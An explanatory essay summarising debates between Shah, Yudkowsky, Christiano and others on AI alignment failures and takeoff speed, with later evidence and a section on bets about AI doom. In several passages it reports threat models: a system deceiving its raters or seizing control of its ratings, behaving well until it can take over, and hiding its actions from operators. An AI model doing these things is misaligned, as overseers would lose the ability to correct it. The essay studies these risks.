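*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) started from more common ground. Shah said in his draft that he was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that plans with a very large impact need it and that people will build systems that do it. He doubted that this reasoning would serve a bad goal. Yudkowsky replied with an argument, filled in by Soares, about which things a system learns in training will carry over to new situations.

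1. Developers can only train a system on tasks where it is too weak to do harm and where people can judge its answers.
2. A pivotal act is very unlike those tasks, so everything depends on what the system carries over from them.
3. Its ability to solve problems will carry over. The patterns of thought behind success in many fields have a simple structure, and training rewards them every day.
4. Its good behaviour will not carry over. Human values have no simple boundary, the tasks themselves don't contain them, and training reaches them only indirectly.
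5. The result is a powerful system with the wrong goal, and the first failure leaves nobody to correct it.

Shah did not think the fourth step could be claimed with confidence. He said that text from the internet already contains a good deal of human values, and that feedback from people is not so far removed from those values. A sufficiently capable AI would already understand human concepts from its early training, he argued, so further training might only need to connect its goals to them. He also used the car comparison to argue against the step. Nobody would accept that training a robot only on blue cars makes it bad at driving red ones, so the newness of a situation does not show that good behaviour will fail there. He repeated that he did not think these systems were safe, only that they were not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe.

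Shah added that some measures could help without solving the problem. For example, an AI that only writes plans could be deadly only if it wrote one so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't see where it led. This raises the level of intelligence at which the AI becomes deadly, perhaps enough for AI to do something decisive before reaching that level.

Shah and Yudkowsky spent much of the first evening on a misunderstanding about corrigibility. Shah offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a counterexample. In this design, a machine is unsure what people want and learns it by watching and asking. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine stops listening once it thinks it knows enough. This does no harm if it has learned the right thing, but corrigibility is meant for cases where it has not. By the next day Shah was distinguishing between surviving a mistake and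 converging on what is good, and he thanked the others for the distinction, which was new to him. Everyone then agreed that a rational agent could try to learn what people want. According to Soares, the hard part is aiming a powerful system at that goal, or at any goal.

### The cruxes they tried

Shah wished that Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent longer on whether narrow AI could do alignment research better than humans. When Yudkowsky demanded concrete examples, Shah suggested AI that labels the parts of a neural network in words, rewrites a network as readable computer code, or looks for inputs that make another system behave badly. Yudkowsky replied that this had always been the plan. He said that if 5% of such ideas worked and somebody could test sixty, three would succeed. People might then have tools good enough to show that a system was planning to kill everyone, he argued, but nobody would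 know how to change that. Shah concluded that they mainly disagreed about how hard the remaining problem would be, rather than about narrow AI.

They next imagined a larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that learns from video games, text, puzzles and robots until it begins to manipulate people. Its makers notice but find only superficial fixes while rivals catch up. Shah thought this could plausibly end in disaster if the makers had no real remedy, and said the scenario was not especially "cruxy" for him either. He wanted to know why the system would have a bad goal to begin with.

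Shah's next candidate was the idea that people must succeed on the first try. He accepted that if the first AI nobody can control is misaligned, everyone dies. He mostly rejected the stronger claim that people can learn almost nothing about that moment from experiments on controllable systems, and thought anyone who believed it would naturally be confident of doom. Yudkowsky did not hold the stronger claim. He gave the example of researchers in the 1950s who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer, and who learned from failing that the problem was hard, but not how to solve it. They still disagreed about how much people can learn from early failures, which is a narrower question than the one Shah had proposed.

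Shah was still puzzled by how sure the others were. Yudkowsky replied that when engineers work with powerful forces, most surprises are bad, and that rockets tend to explode unless someone prevents every way they might. He argued that optimists could foresee becoming pessimists as their ideas failed, so they should be pessimists already. This argument uses the rule about averages again, but the rule doesn't imply that optimists should expect to become more pessimistic. Soares thought optimists would reply that alignment wasn't obviously this kind of problem, since many things do turn out to be easy.

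Yudkowsky also called himself a time traveller from a future in which the early hopes had failed. A reader quoted in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans* objected that this invites people to change their beliefs based on testimony from a survivor who does not exist. Shah proposed a bet on whether researchers would become more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail, but withdrew it when he realised that Yudkowsky meant a failure that would kill everyone.

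By the last conversation, Shah thought some of Yudkowsky's answers were circular, because Shah had asked why a system would have a bad goal and Yudkowsky had explained what such a system would do. Shah himself listed four possible reasons: few goals are good ones, human feedback is imperfect, a system with a bad goal might behave well until it could take over, and humans do not pursue what evolution selected them for.

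Yudkowsky replied later, first returning to the analogy with evolution. He then argued that even a system that learned perfectly from people's ratings would be fatal, because those ratings contain systematic errors. The system would learn that it could also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the ratings. This second argument is more specific than anything on Shah's list, but Shah had already said he understood both kinds of argument, without necessarily agreeing with them. Evolution may also be a poor guide, because AI developers are more like animal breeders, who select for tameness on purpose and watch the results.

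Yudkowsky hoped they might learn something from an experiment at Redwood Research, an alignment organisation that was trying to teach a model to recognise violence in text written by GPT-3. If researchers could find enough unusual cases, they might see what the model had learned in place of the intended rule. Shah expected GPT-3 to learn something different from what people meant, but thought a system that already understood the concepts might come close enough. A failure in the weaker model would therefore not have convinced him that a more capable one would also fail.

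More capable models haven't settled the disagreement either. Shah told 80,000 Hours that their good behaviour does not much reassure him, and MIRI still argues from evolution. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* disputes one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so the camps still disagree about what motives a safe system needs.

### Mechanisms and wishes

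The last candidate was about how to reason. Yudkowsky compared optimists to alchemists who want one metal to combine the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the way flesh heals. They can keep hoping for this as long as they know nothing about what gives materials their properties. He thought any consistent account of how a system works internally would be less hopeful than a list of features someone wants it to have. Shah said something like this might be a crux for him. He would have asked whether to trust arguments about a system's internal mechanisms more than arguments about what its training selects for, but he put off that discussion.

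He returned to it in MIRI's closing discussion, where Matthew Gray defended Yudkowsky's point with an arithmetic example. If you estimate the share of whole numbers that have two properties by multiplying the shares that have each one, you get 25% for "even" and "odd". The true share is zero, so your estimate leads you to expect numbers that cannot exist.

Shah replied with the example of a number being "even" and "divisible by 4". Multiplying the two probabilities gives 12.5%, but the true chance that a number is both is 25%. Ignoring how properties are connected can thus make an estimate too high or too low. He agreed that someone who made such an estimate for many schemes, and treated each as a separate chance of success, would make systematic errors, but he denied that he reasoned this way. If each of ten schemes has a 10% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at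 least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it may be no more than 10%.

Gray answered that he was asking whether people searching for a solution hope for features that conflict. He gave the example of plans for growing meat in tanks. Some of the expected savings required larger tanks and others smaller ones, so the planners could not have them all. Shah granted that his method would look too optimistic if it missed such a conflict. Gray had already said it was reasonable to suspect nearly anyone of a bias towards optimism, so their disagreement had shifted from AI to the habits of the person arguing.

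### What the participants made of it

Only Ngo gave a figure for how much he had changed his mind. In a comment dated 12 November, he wrote that the debate had moved him "about 15% of the way towards Eliezer's position". Most of that shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate on alignment, rather than from the long discussion of consequentialism. Ngo did not state a probability of disaster before or after the debate, so the 15% can't be converted into percentage points.

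After the second session, he said that he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's view of consequentialism, if not its details. He still thought the underlying intuitions were not compelling enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusions, and he advised against further debate of the same kind. He suggested that people instead try to think as Yudkowsky does until they could derive his conclusions for themselves, and then look for clearer cruxes. He made much the same complaint about abstraction in his later interview for Manifold.

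Shah's gain in understanding is easier to check, because Soares tested it. He asked Shah what MIRI thinks is still difficult once a system is supposed to work out what people really want. Shah answered that nobody can train a system directly on that goal, that even if they could, the system might learn a different one, and that racing between developers and a fast takeoff make both problems worse. Soares called this answer "passable" but incomplete. Shah also dropped his mistaken belief that Yudkowsky thought a rational agent could not learn what to value.

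None of this changed Shah's views much. In the closing discussion he said that his own model tracked reality better than Yudkowsky's. Alignment Newsletter (2022) published his revised summary of the Ngo debate. Jimenez (2023), in *Shah (DeepMind) and Leahy (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, summarised a conversation from December 2022 in which Shah was again the less pessimistic participant.

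Yudkowsky reported no change in his estimate. He said that arguments about specific technical proposals sometimes make progress, but that he didn't know how to change people who cannot see what kind of story they are in. Soares was pleased with the first two sessions, which went slightly better than he expected. In a later post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he complained that nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts of alignment. Jaan Tallinn, who followed and commented on the talks, learned a few things from the abstract discussion with Shah, but felt that the participants made more tangible progress when they imagined what a larger MuZero would do.

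## The dispute over takeoff speed

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI progress in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project could leave everyone else behind once its system became good at improving itself. He calls this runaway improvement "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance field by field, through many small improvements by many groups, with no leader far ahead of its rivals.

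By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had refuted Hanson. Besides GPT-3, he cited DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol when forecasters gave it a 20% chance, and AlphaFold 2 had astonished specialists in protein folding. But none of these systems had improved itself, so they don't show that self-improvement would put one project far ahead. Yudkowsky saw Hanson's assumptions again in an essay by Christiano, and on 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano began arguing about it.

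### What "slow" means

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) turns the dispute into a question about economic growth. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano put growth in 2021 at 3% to 4%, which doubles output in roughly twenty years.

These invented figures show a takeoff of each kind.

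| Growth in world output | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 12% | 4% |
| Year 2 | 18% | 4% |
| Year 3 | 22% | 4% |
| Year 4 | 26% | 4% |
| Output after four years, compared with the start | 2.03 times | 1.17 times |
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |

The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, any one-year doubling would also complete a four-year doubling, so a fast takeoff would pass the test for a slow one.

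The explosive year is the same in both columns. The takeoff in the first column is called "slow" because AI has already doubled the economy before that year, so people have felt its effects for years. Christiano therefore said that a slower takeoff means faster progress, and that extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening.

Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to say that AI has its effects earlier in a slow takeoff, because that is true only if you count back from the arrival of superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the big effects might come later if you count forward from 2021. He added that Christiano had misdescribed the other side. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% until an AI killed everyone, not to leap from 3% to 3,000%.

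Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which he thinks would be nearly as valuable. If a company could raise enough money to train a system able to take over the world, another could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a system able to transform the world but not take it over, and collected enormous profits in between. Investors would notice this, so by the time AI is that powerful, they should have put trillions of dollars into it, and an industry of that size has few easy discoveries left to make.

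He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He expects that at some point AI will make the whole research community twice as productive, even with the delays that people still cause. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so he too expects the last stage to be very fast. But he expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. He sees no reason why it should be useless for years and then suddenly double its ability every ten seconds.

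A week later Cotra joined the discussion. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to foom in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve every year. At that rate, the two systems would be built about thirteen years apart, and the slower one would finish long before anyone built the faster one. Yudkowsky doubted that the gap was clearly longer than two years. If it is shorter, the faster system would finish first, and most of the warning would disappear.

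### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of the decisive system will exist, but denies that their effects must be only a little weaker. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times the size of the one before, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, and if the factor is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold, even though the two reactors could be almost identical in design. Physicists had a nearly critical reactor an hour before they had the first critical one, but the outside world learned nothing from it.

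He thinks AI could face several thresholds of this kind. For example, a system that could hide 95% of what it was doing would hold back because its operators would catch it if it acted, whereas one that could hide everything would act. He also thinks an AI could fall just short of the level at which each improvement makes the next one easier.

Yudkowsky expects governments and companies to keep most of the benefits of weaker AI out of the economy, in which case economic data would not reveal such a threshold. He pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait much longer for permission to sell it. A car that drives itself well in 99% of situations is almost worthless. Governments that wanted to double output could open their borders and let people build houses, but they don't. He therefore expects growth to stay on trend until an AI is powerful enough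 to ignore the rules.

Christiano replied that industries such as semiconductors, solar panels, robots and factory equipment would grow first, and he thought it unlikely that every country would obstruct them. Cotra added chip design, software and shipping logistics, which regulators mostly leave alone. Yudkowsky conceded that if AI did speed up the whole cycle of making chips, that would matter more to a foom than the economic effects he usually thinks about.

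Yudkowsky also objected that the investors in Christiano's account seem to know in advance which line of research leads to AGI. The builders of the first aeroplane and the first reactor worked at the edges of much larger fields, where few others had invested. Companies could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI while a small project outside the main line of research produced the decisive system. Christiano answered that inventions from such neglected areas usually work poorly at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to be improved greatly before it mattered to travellers, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. He regarded the atomic bomb as the most extreme case on record, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars.

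Yudkowsky's examples show that a small difference in design can make a large difference in effect, but not that AI is near a point where this happens. Christiano argues from what usually happens to technologies that attract a lot of investment, which is a reason to think a sudden jump is unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

### Go, chess and Atari games

The two men hoped that past cases would show whose view fitted better, and they began with AlphaGo. According to figures Christiano gave in the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Go programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind's best later system stood about 3,200 points above a program from 2012. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the old rate, but DeepMind made it in about five. Christiano allowed for faster hardware and for the way a program's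 results against copies of itself exaggerate its lead. He had first put DeepMind about five years ahead of the earlier trend, but after this calculation his best guess was ten.

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a warning that AI progress can break from its trends. He suspected that after a surprise, people choose whichever measure makes it look predictable. However, Christiano's graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously spent on computer Go. Individual programmers had built most of the earlier systems, and then a large company assigned a team to the problem. He expects jumps in neglected areas and thinks they will become rarer as AI attracts more money.

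Chess could have tested this explanation, because people had worked on chess programs much harder and for longer. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to guess what a graph of the programs' strength would look like. Yudkowsky guessed a small jump at Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, then a flat stretch, then another jump when DeepMind turned to chess, but he said he had no strong opinion. Christiano found a list of ratings by year but admitted that it stopped too early to show how much neural networks had added, and they left the comparison unfinished.

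In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Yudkowsky said the result, if real, falsified Christiano's view in the part of AI research closest to AGI. The writer Gwern estimated that the best comparable program would have needed four times as many frames. Christiano thought earlier methods had improved by factors of about four and two in the previous two years, so another factor of four did not amaze him. He said few people had tried to learn these games from so little play, and that simply combining two published methods would have beaten the record.

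Ngo objected that DeepMind treated Atari games, and learning from little data, as steps towards AGI. He argued that if investors and researchers pursue whatever leads to AGI, DeepMind should not have left such an easy gain to others. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about this test. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard and failed.

Yudkowsky then pointed out that if Christiano could excuse this jump because the area was neglected, he could also excuse the last jump before the world ends. When Yudkowsky asked whether his view depended on the path to AGI running through mainstream industry, Christiano agreed that it did. He expected any research that led to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, to attract more effort than language models did in 2021. Near that point, he said, even one large surprise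 from a neglected area would seriously challenge his view. This was the clearest statement in the exchange of what would count against him, but it applies only when transformative AI is near. Yudkowsky also noted that Christiano shouldn't count smooth progress on unprofitable tests as evidence for his view if jumps on them can't count against it.

### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky often compares humans with chimpanzees, which he says have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans but less than 10% of the effect on their surroundings. He concludes that a small change in design can produce an enormous gain in general ability. Christiano had answered in his essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful to an economy. AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky accepted that AI might develop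 differently for this reason, but didn't think it justified assuming that it will.

They also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly size. He calculated from the effect of brain size among people that a chimpanzee should be about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40, which seemed roughly right to him. Yudkowsky thought the comparison unfair, because most people with an IQ that low have suffered some kind of damage. He asked why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, had not become intelligent first, or large dinosaurs long before them. He concluded that human ancestors must have had better mental "software", which made the benefits of a bigger brain outweigh its drawbacks.

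Cotra pointed out that this argument places the improvement between dinosaurs and primates, rather than between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky said his model did not require a major innovation in the later period the way it did in the earlier one, though he expected many smaller changes had occurred. This weakens the example, because a long build-up followed by growth in size is close to what Christiano expects of AI.

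About six weeks later Yudkowsky tried an analogy about running. An investor who wanted faster animals, long before civilisation, would improve the muscles of cheetahs and perhaps copy falcons, but would see nothing to copy in humans, who are slow. Human intelligence produces something faster than a cheetah only after a great deal of it has built up. Yudkowsky's point was that people investing in profitable AI could miss the path to AGI in the same way. Christiano conceded that the way humans beat all other species looked more like Yudkowsky's account than his own. But he thought the analogy left out the main point, that humans are very good at breeding animals. Somebody trying to improve cheetahs could use human intelligence long before it could build a car, and he expected developers to find such uses for early AI.

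### Why they could not find a bet

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying reality would surprise people like him, and offered to bet on almost anything, including the revenue of coding tools, test scores, robotics, wages and the size of industries. Yudkowsky replied that he needed an actual disagreement. In a comment on the first log, he described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". In Christiano's story, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both men therefore expected existing trends to continue for the next few years, and each thought the present matched his own theory.

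Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to far exceeding people at it. He thought this had already happened faster in Go than in chess. Christiano was eager to bet on the prediction, but Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect the data and find such a trend, and that Christiano would then also predict that it would continue. Cotra suggested taking a set of tests and betting on how many would break above trend. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected developers to target any well-known test, which would help keep its results on trend whatever happened to real ability.

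In a later exchange, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky looked for events that would just feel more like the world one side predicted than the world the other did. Yudkowsky suggested a computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before AI had much effect on growth. Christiano gave a one in three chance that the proof would come before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky expected the proof to come first, mainly because he doubted that growth would ever reach that level. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at between 40% and 65%. They could have bet on which would come first, but Christiano said that an early proof would not surprise him much, so it would have been weak evidence about takeoff.

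Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to identifying a specific disagreement when they discussed clever ideas. Christiano said he would be surprised if one cheap innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had once done so. By his reading of the original paper, it was equivalent to about 100 times as much computing for translation from English to German, and about 10 times as much for English to French. He expected gains of that size to die out as the field grew more crowded, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. Yudkowsky called this a very promising point of difference, but they still had to decide what counted as a single idea, and how much earlier work there had to be before a jump was surprising.

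Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, later reported that they had found no clean disagreement in which Yudkowsky considered something very unlikely and which would be settled before the end. In the comments, Yudkowsky recalled three events that he had named as likelier in Christiano's world than in his own:

- ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year
- the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends
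- somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model.

Christiano would earn credit if any of these happened, because he predicted them more strongly, but they wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who didn't claim they were impossible. In September 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that the $10 trillion model was about twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. If it came about, someone who had trusted both men equally should then give Christiano's view twenty times the weight of Yudkowsky's.

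Christiano turned out not to expect two of the three. He did not foresee many programmers earning that much, and he thought people would face the danger from misaligned AI before anybody spent $10 trillion on one model. He was willing to bet on growth but could not find a fair way to pay Yudkowsky, because Christiano would win as soon as the economy doubled over four years, while Yudkowsky could win only once it was clear that no time was left for such a doubling. Christiano suggested paying him if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, though he admitted that a bet that paid out only right before the end was unsatisfying. Yudkowsky might never collect even on those terms, because he expected people to die before growth changed at all.

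Christiano and Yudkowsky made only one public bet, on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano thought AI for math competitions had hardly any trend to extrapolate and little money at stake, and he said the bet bore only slightly on their main disagreement.

### The record to late 2026

World output has not come close to doubling in four years. This doesn't count against either man's view, because Yudkowsky expects no such doubling and Christiano said in early 2022 that transformative AI had only a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. The speed at which AI has improved and spread is better evidence.

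The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen steadily, at about 15 points a year. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Two and a half years without another break fit Christiano's expectation of smooth progress in a crowded field. But Yudkowsky had also said that trends on popular tests would mostly hold, with an occasional upward break like the one in 2024, so the index is slight evidence for Christiano's view at most.

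METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. This "time horizon" is based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Christiano can cite the lack of a sudden jump, while Yudkowsky can cite the faster growth. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The tasks therefore could not reliably show whether models were approaching a threshold beyond that level.

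Christiano's best evidence is revenue. In 2021 he said he expected the AI industry to grow to absurd levels quite fast, and that slow growth would be a significant sign that he was living in Yudkowsky's world. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), and had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Yudkowsky had doubted that AI could earn so much while regulators stood in its way, though he allowed for exceptions in lightly regulated products such as coding tools and chatbot companions. Coding tools and chatbots are much of what AI companies like OpenAI sell, so their revenue doesn't show that AI can transform the rest of the economy.

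One of Christiano's market predictions looks worse. In 2021 he expected competitors to reduce the large markup on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's shares to lag behind those of other companies that depend on AI. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $96 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). Revenue doesn't measure markup or share price, but this growth is hard to reconcile with rivals quickly eroding Nvidia's lead. Yudkowsky declined to predict the opposite, so the result doesn't count in his favor.

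AI has also begun to do a noticeable share of AI research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are weak evidence about the exact share. If they are even roughly right, they support Christiano, who expected AI to take over this work gradually before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky had said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, but so large a rise in six months is also consistent with his view of a fast takeoff.

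Christiano's milestone was an AI that makes the whole field twice as productive, which is harder to reach than an AI that writes a large share of the code. Epoch's index shows no sign of this yet, since the best score has risen at about the same rate since 2024. This evidence is indirect, because each further point might take more research, and a steady rate could then hide a rise in productivity.

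People in the AI industry now also disagree about whether a feedback loop has started. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was beginning to improve itself "across the industry". Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The same month, more than twenty researchers published a paper on the subject. In some of their tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). The researchers reached that date by extending trends, as Christiano would, but the point at which a loop begins to sustain itself is also the threshold Yudkowsky has in mind. The forecast does not support one view over the other until someone can observe whether progress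 speeds up over years or all at once.

Christiano has made at least one concession to the other side. In 2022 he wrote that an Olympiad gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A commenter on the post says Christiano has since confirmed the win.

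## What a bet about AI can and cannot test

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not find a bet that would settle how fast AI will take off, but other people have bet money on AI progress, and a few have bet on whether AI will kill everyone. Anyone who accepts such a bet must say in advance what would count as being wrong, which few people did in the dialogues.

### The argument over betting

The best-known slogan for betting comes from the economist Alex Tabarrok's *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012). Tabarrok proposed that a blind trust should bet part of the American election forecaster Nate Silver's salary on the result, choosing a side at random and telling him which only after the election. Silver could not gain by favouring a candidate, so his best protection would be to get the odds right. In *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok added that betting also reduces the amount of nonsense people say,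 because those who may have to bet think more carefully before they speak.

Robin Hanson, who has long promoted prediction markets, takes the same side. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, defended both men on the economics site Econlib (2013). He summarised their case as the claim that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right. He promises never to shame an opponent who loses, because he thinks someone who bets and loses has more honour than people who only talk.

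Tyler Cowen, another economist, feared that scholars who felt obliged to bet would keep quiet about new ideas. He thought people's investments were their real bets. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the betting norm burdens only people who think aloud and then refuse to back down when they hear good criticism. He added that an investment portfolio reflects opinions on a narrow range of questions.

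Cowen's point has some force in the AI debate, where people have staked their careers. *A bet for Samo Burja* comes from someone who had left a well-paid machine learning job three years earlier to work on AI safety, and who could not afford a large bet. It offers to bet $1,000 against $100 that somebody will invent AGI within five years, which is worth doing only if you think the chance is above 91%. The lost salary is probably better evidence of sincerity than the $1,000, but unlike the bet, it has no deadline by which the writer will be proved right or wrong.

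A bet can also hide what someone thinks. The blogger Noah Smith once arranged several bets so that he could not lose. Tabarrok conceded that these bets revealed nothing about Smith's beliefs, but replied that most bets are too unusual to offset with another bet.

### Why both sides expect to gain

Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 20%. They agree to bet at 40%, so the first puts 40 into a pot and the second puts in 60. The first takes the 100 if the event happens, and the second takes it if not. The first expects to receive 60 on average for a stake of 40, and the second expects 80 for a stake of 60, so each expects to gain 20.

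Any price between 20% and 60% would suit them both. At 50%, the first would expect to gain 10 and the second 30. Their expected gains always add up to 40, the gap between their probabilities. Their actual gains add up to zero, because money only passes from one to the other.

A bet at 40% shows only that one person thinks the chance is above 40% and the other thinks it is below. Observers often read more into it. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet that AI would pass no more than one of seven milestones by a given date. One person accepted the version that ends in 2030, staking $1,500 against their $500. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and he thought his chance was higher than that.

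### Epistemic credit

The money that changes hands doesn't measure how much better the winner's forecast was. A person who thought the event 41% likely and a person who thought it 99% likely would win the same amount at a price of 40%. Epistemic credit is the extra weight a forecaster's view earns when an event to which they gave a higher probability happens. It equals

log₂(A's probability for what happened ÷ B's probability for what happened)

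and the unit is the bit. If you trusted both people equally beforehand, one bit in A's favour means that you should now give A's view twice the weight of B's. Two bits mean four times the weight, and bits from separate questions add up. The factor of twenty that Yudkowsky gave for a $10 trillion AI model would be worth about 4.3 bits to Christiano.

| A's probability | B's probability | What happened | Credit |
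|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | The event | 1.58 bits to A |
| 60% | 20% | No event | 1 bit to B |
| 2% | 1% | The event | 1 bit to A |
| 90% | 90% | The event | None |

Credit measures a forecaster's skill relative to the opponent's. In the third row, A earns a full bit even though both forecasters thought the event would almost certainly not happen. In the last row, both forecast well and neither earns anything. Someone can therefore earn a lot of credit by arguing with poor forecasters, while a good forecaster who argues only with equals may earn hardly any.

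In the 60% and 20% example, each person also expects to gain credit from the other, about 0.55 bits for A and 0.48 for B. The Forecasting Research Institute measures how far two people disagree by adding these two expected gains, calculated with base-2 logarithms.

### The winner who cannot collect

If you bet that everyone will die and you are right, nobody can pay you. A writer on Econlib (2010) called a bet that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth within ten years the silliest on offer, because winning it would mean nothing. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first, so that the pessimist can spend the money now and pay back a larger sum later if the world still exists.

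Caplan and Yudkowsky made a bet of this kind in 2017, and Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", or if someone in control of an AI deliberately used it to end the world. He does not win if the world ended because someone built an AGI, thought it was a great idea and turned it loose. Yudkowsky asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets.

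These terms leave out some of what Yudkowsky fears. If AI took permanent control but left people alive, Caplan would still win. The bet also doesn't test the reasoning behind the fear. Caplan (2016) had published a challenge from Yudkowsky, who asked which of his premises Caplan denied, beginning with the thesis that intelligence can serve any compact goal. All of those premises could be true and the world could still be here in 2030 if nobody has built a powerful enough system by then.

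Paying in advance also turns the bet into a loan. Yudkowsky received $100 and has to repay double after thirteen years, unless everyone is dead, in which case a bank could not collect on a loan either. The doubling amounts to interest of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

Agreeing to a prepaid bet, in which the pessimist gets money now and repays more later if the world hasn't ended, reveals little about anyone's probability of doom. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere is better off with an ordinary loan, however likely doom is, because neither debt would have to be repaid if the world ended. If the bet is the cheapest loan available, it might attract even someone who thinks doom is impossible but needs cash. Three public bets of this kind have had very different interest rates.

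| Prepaid bet | Paid in advance | To be repaid, adjusted for inflation | Time | Yearly interest above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% |

Vasco Grilo explains the largest of these bets in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year and wanted more money to donate to animal welfare. Greg Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it about 90% likely to end in doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn will repay double in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

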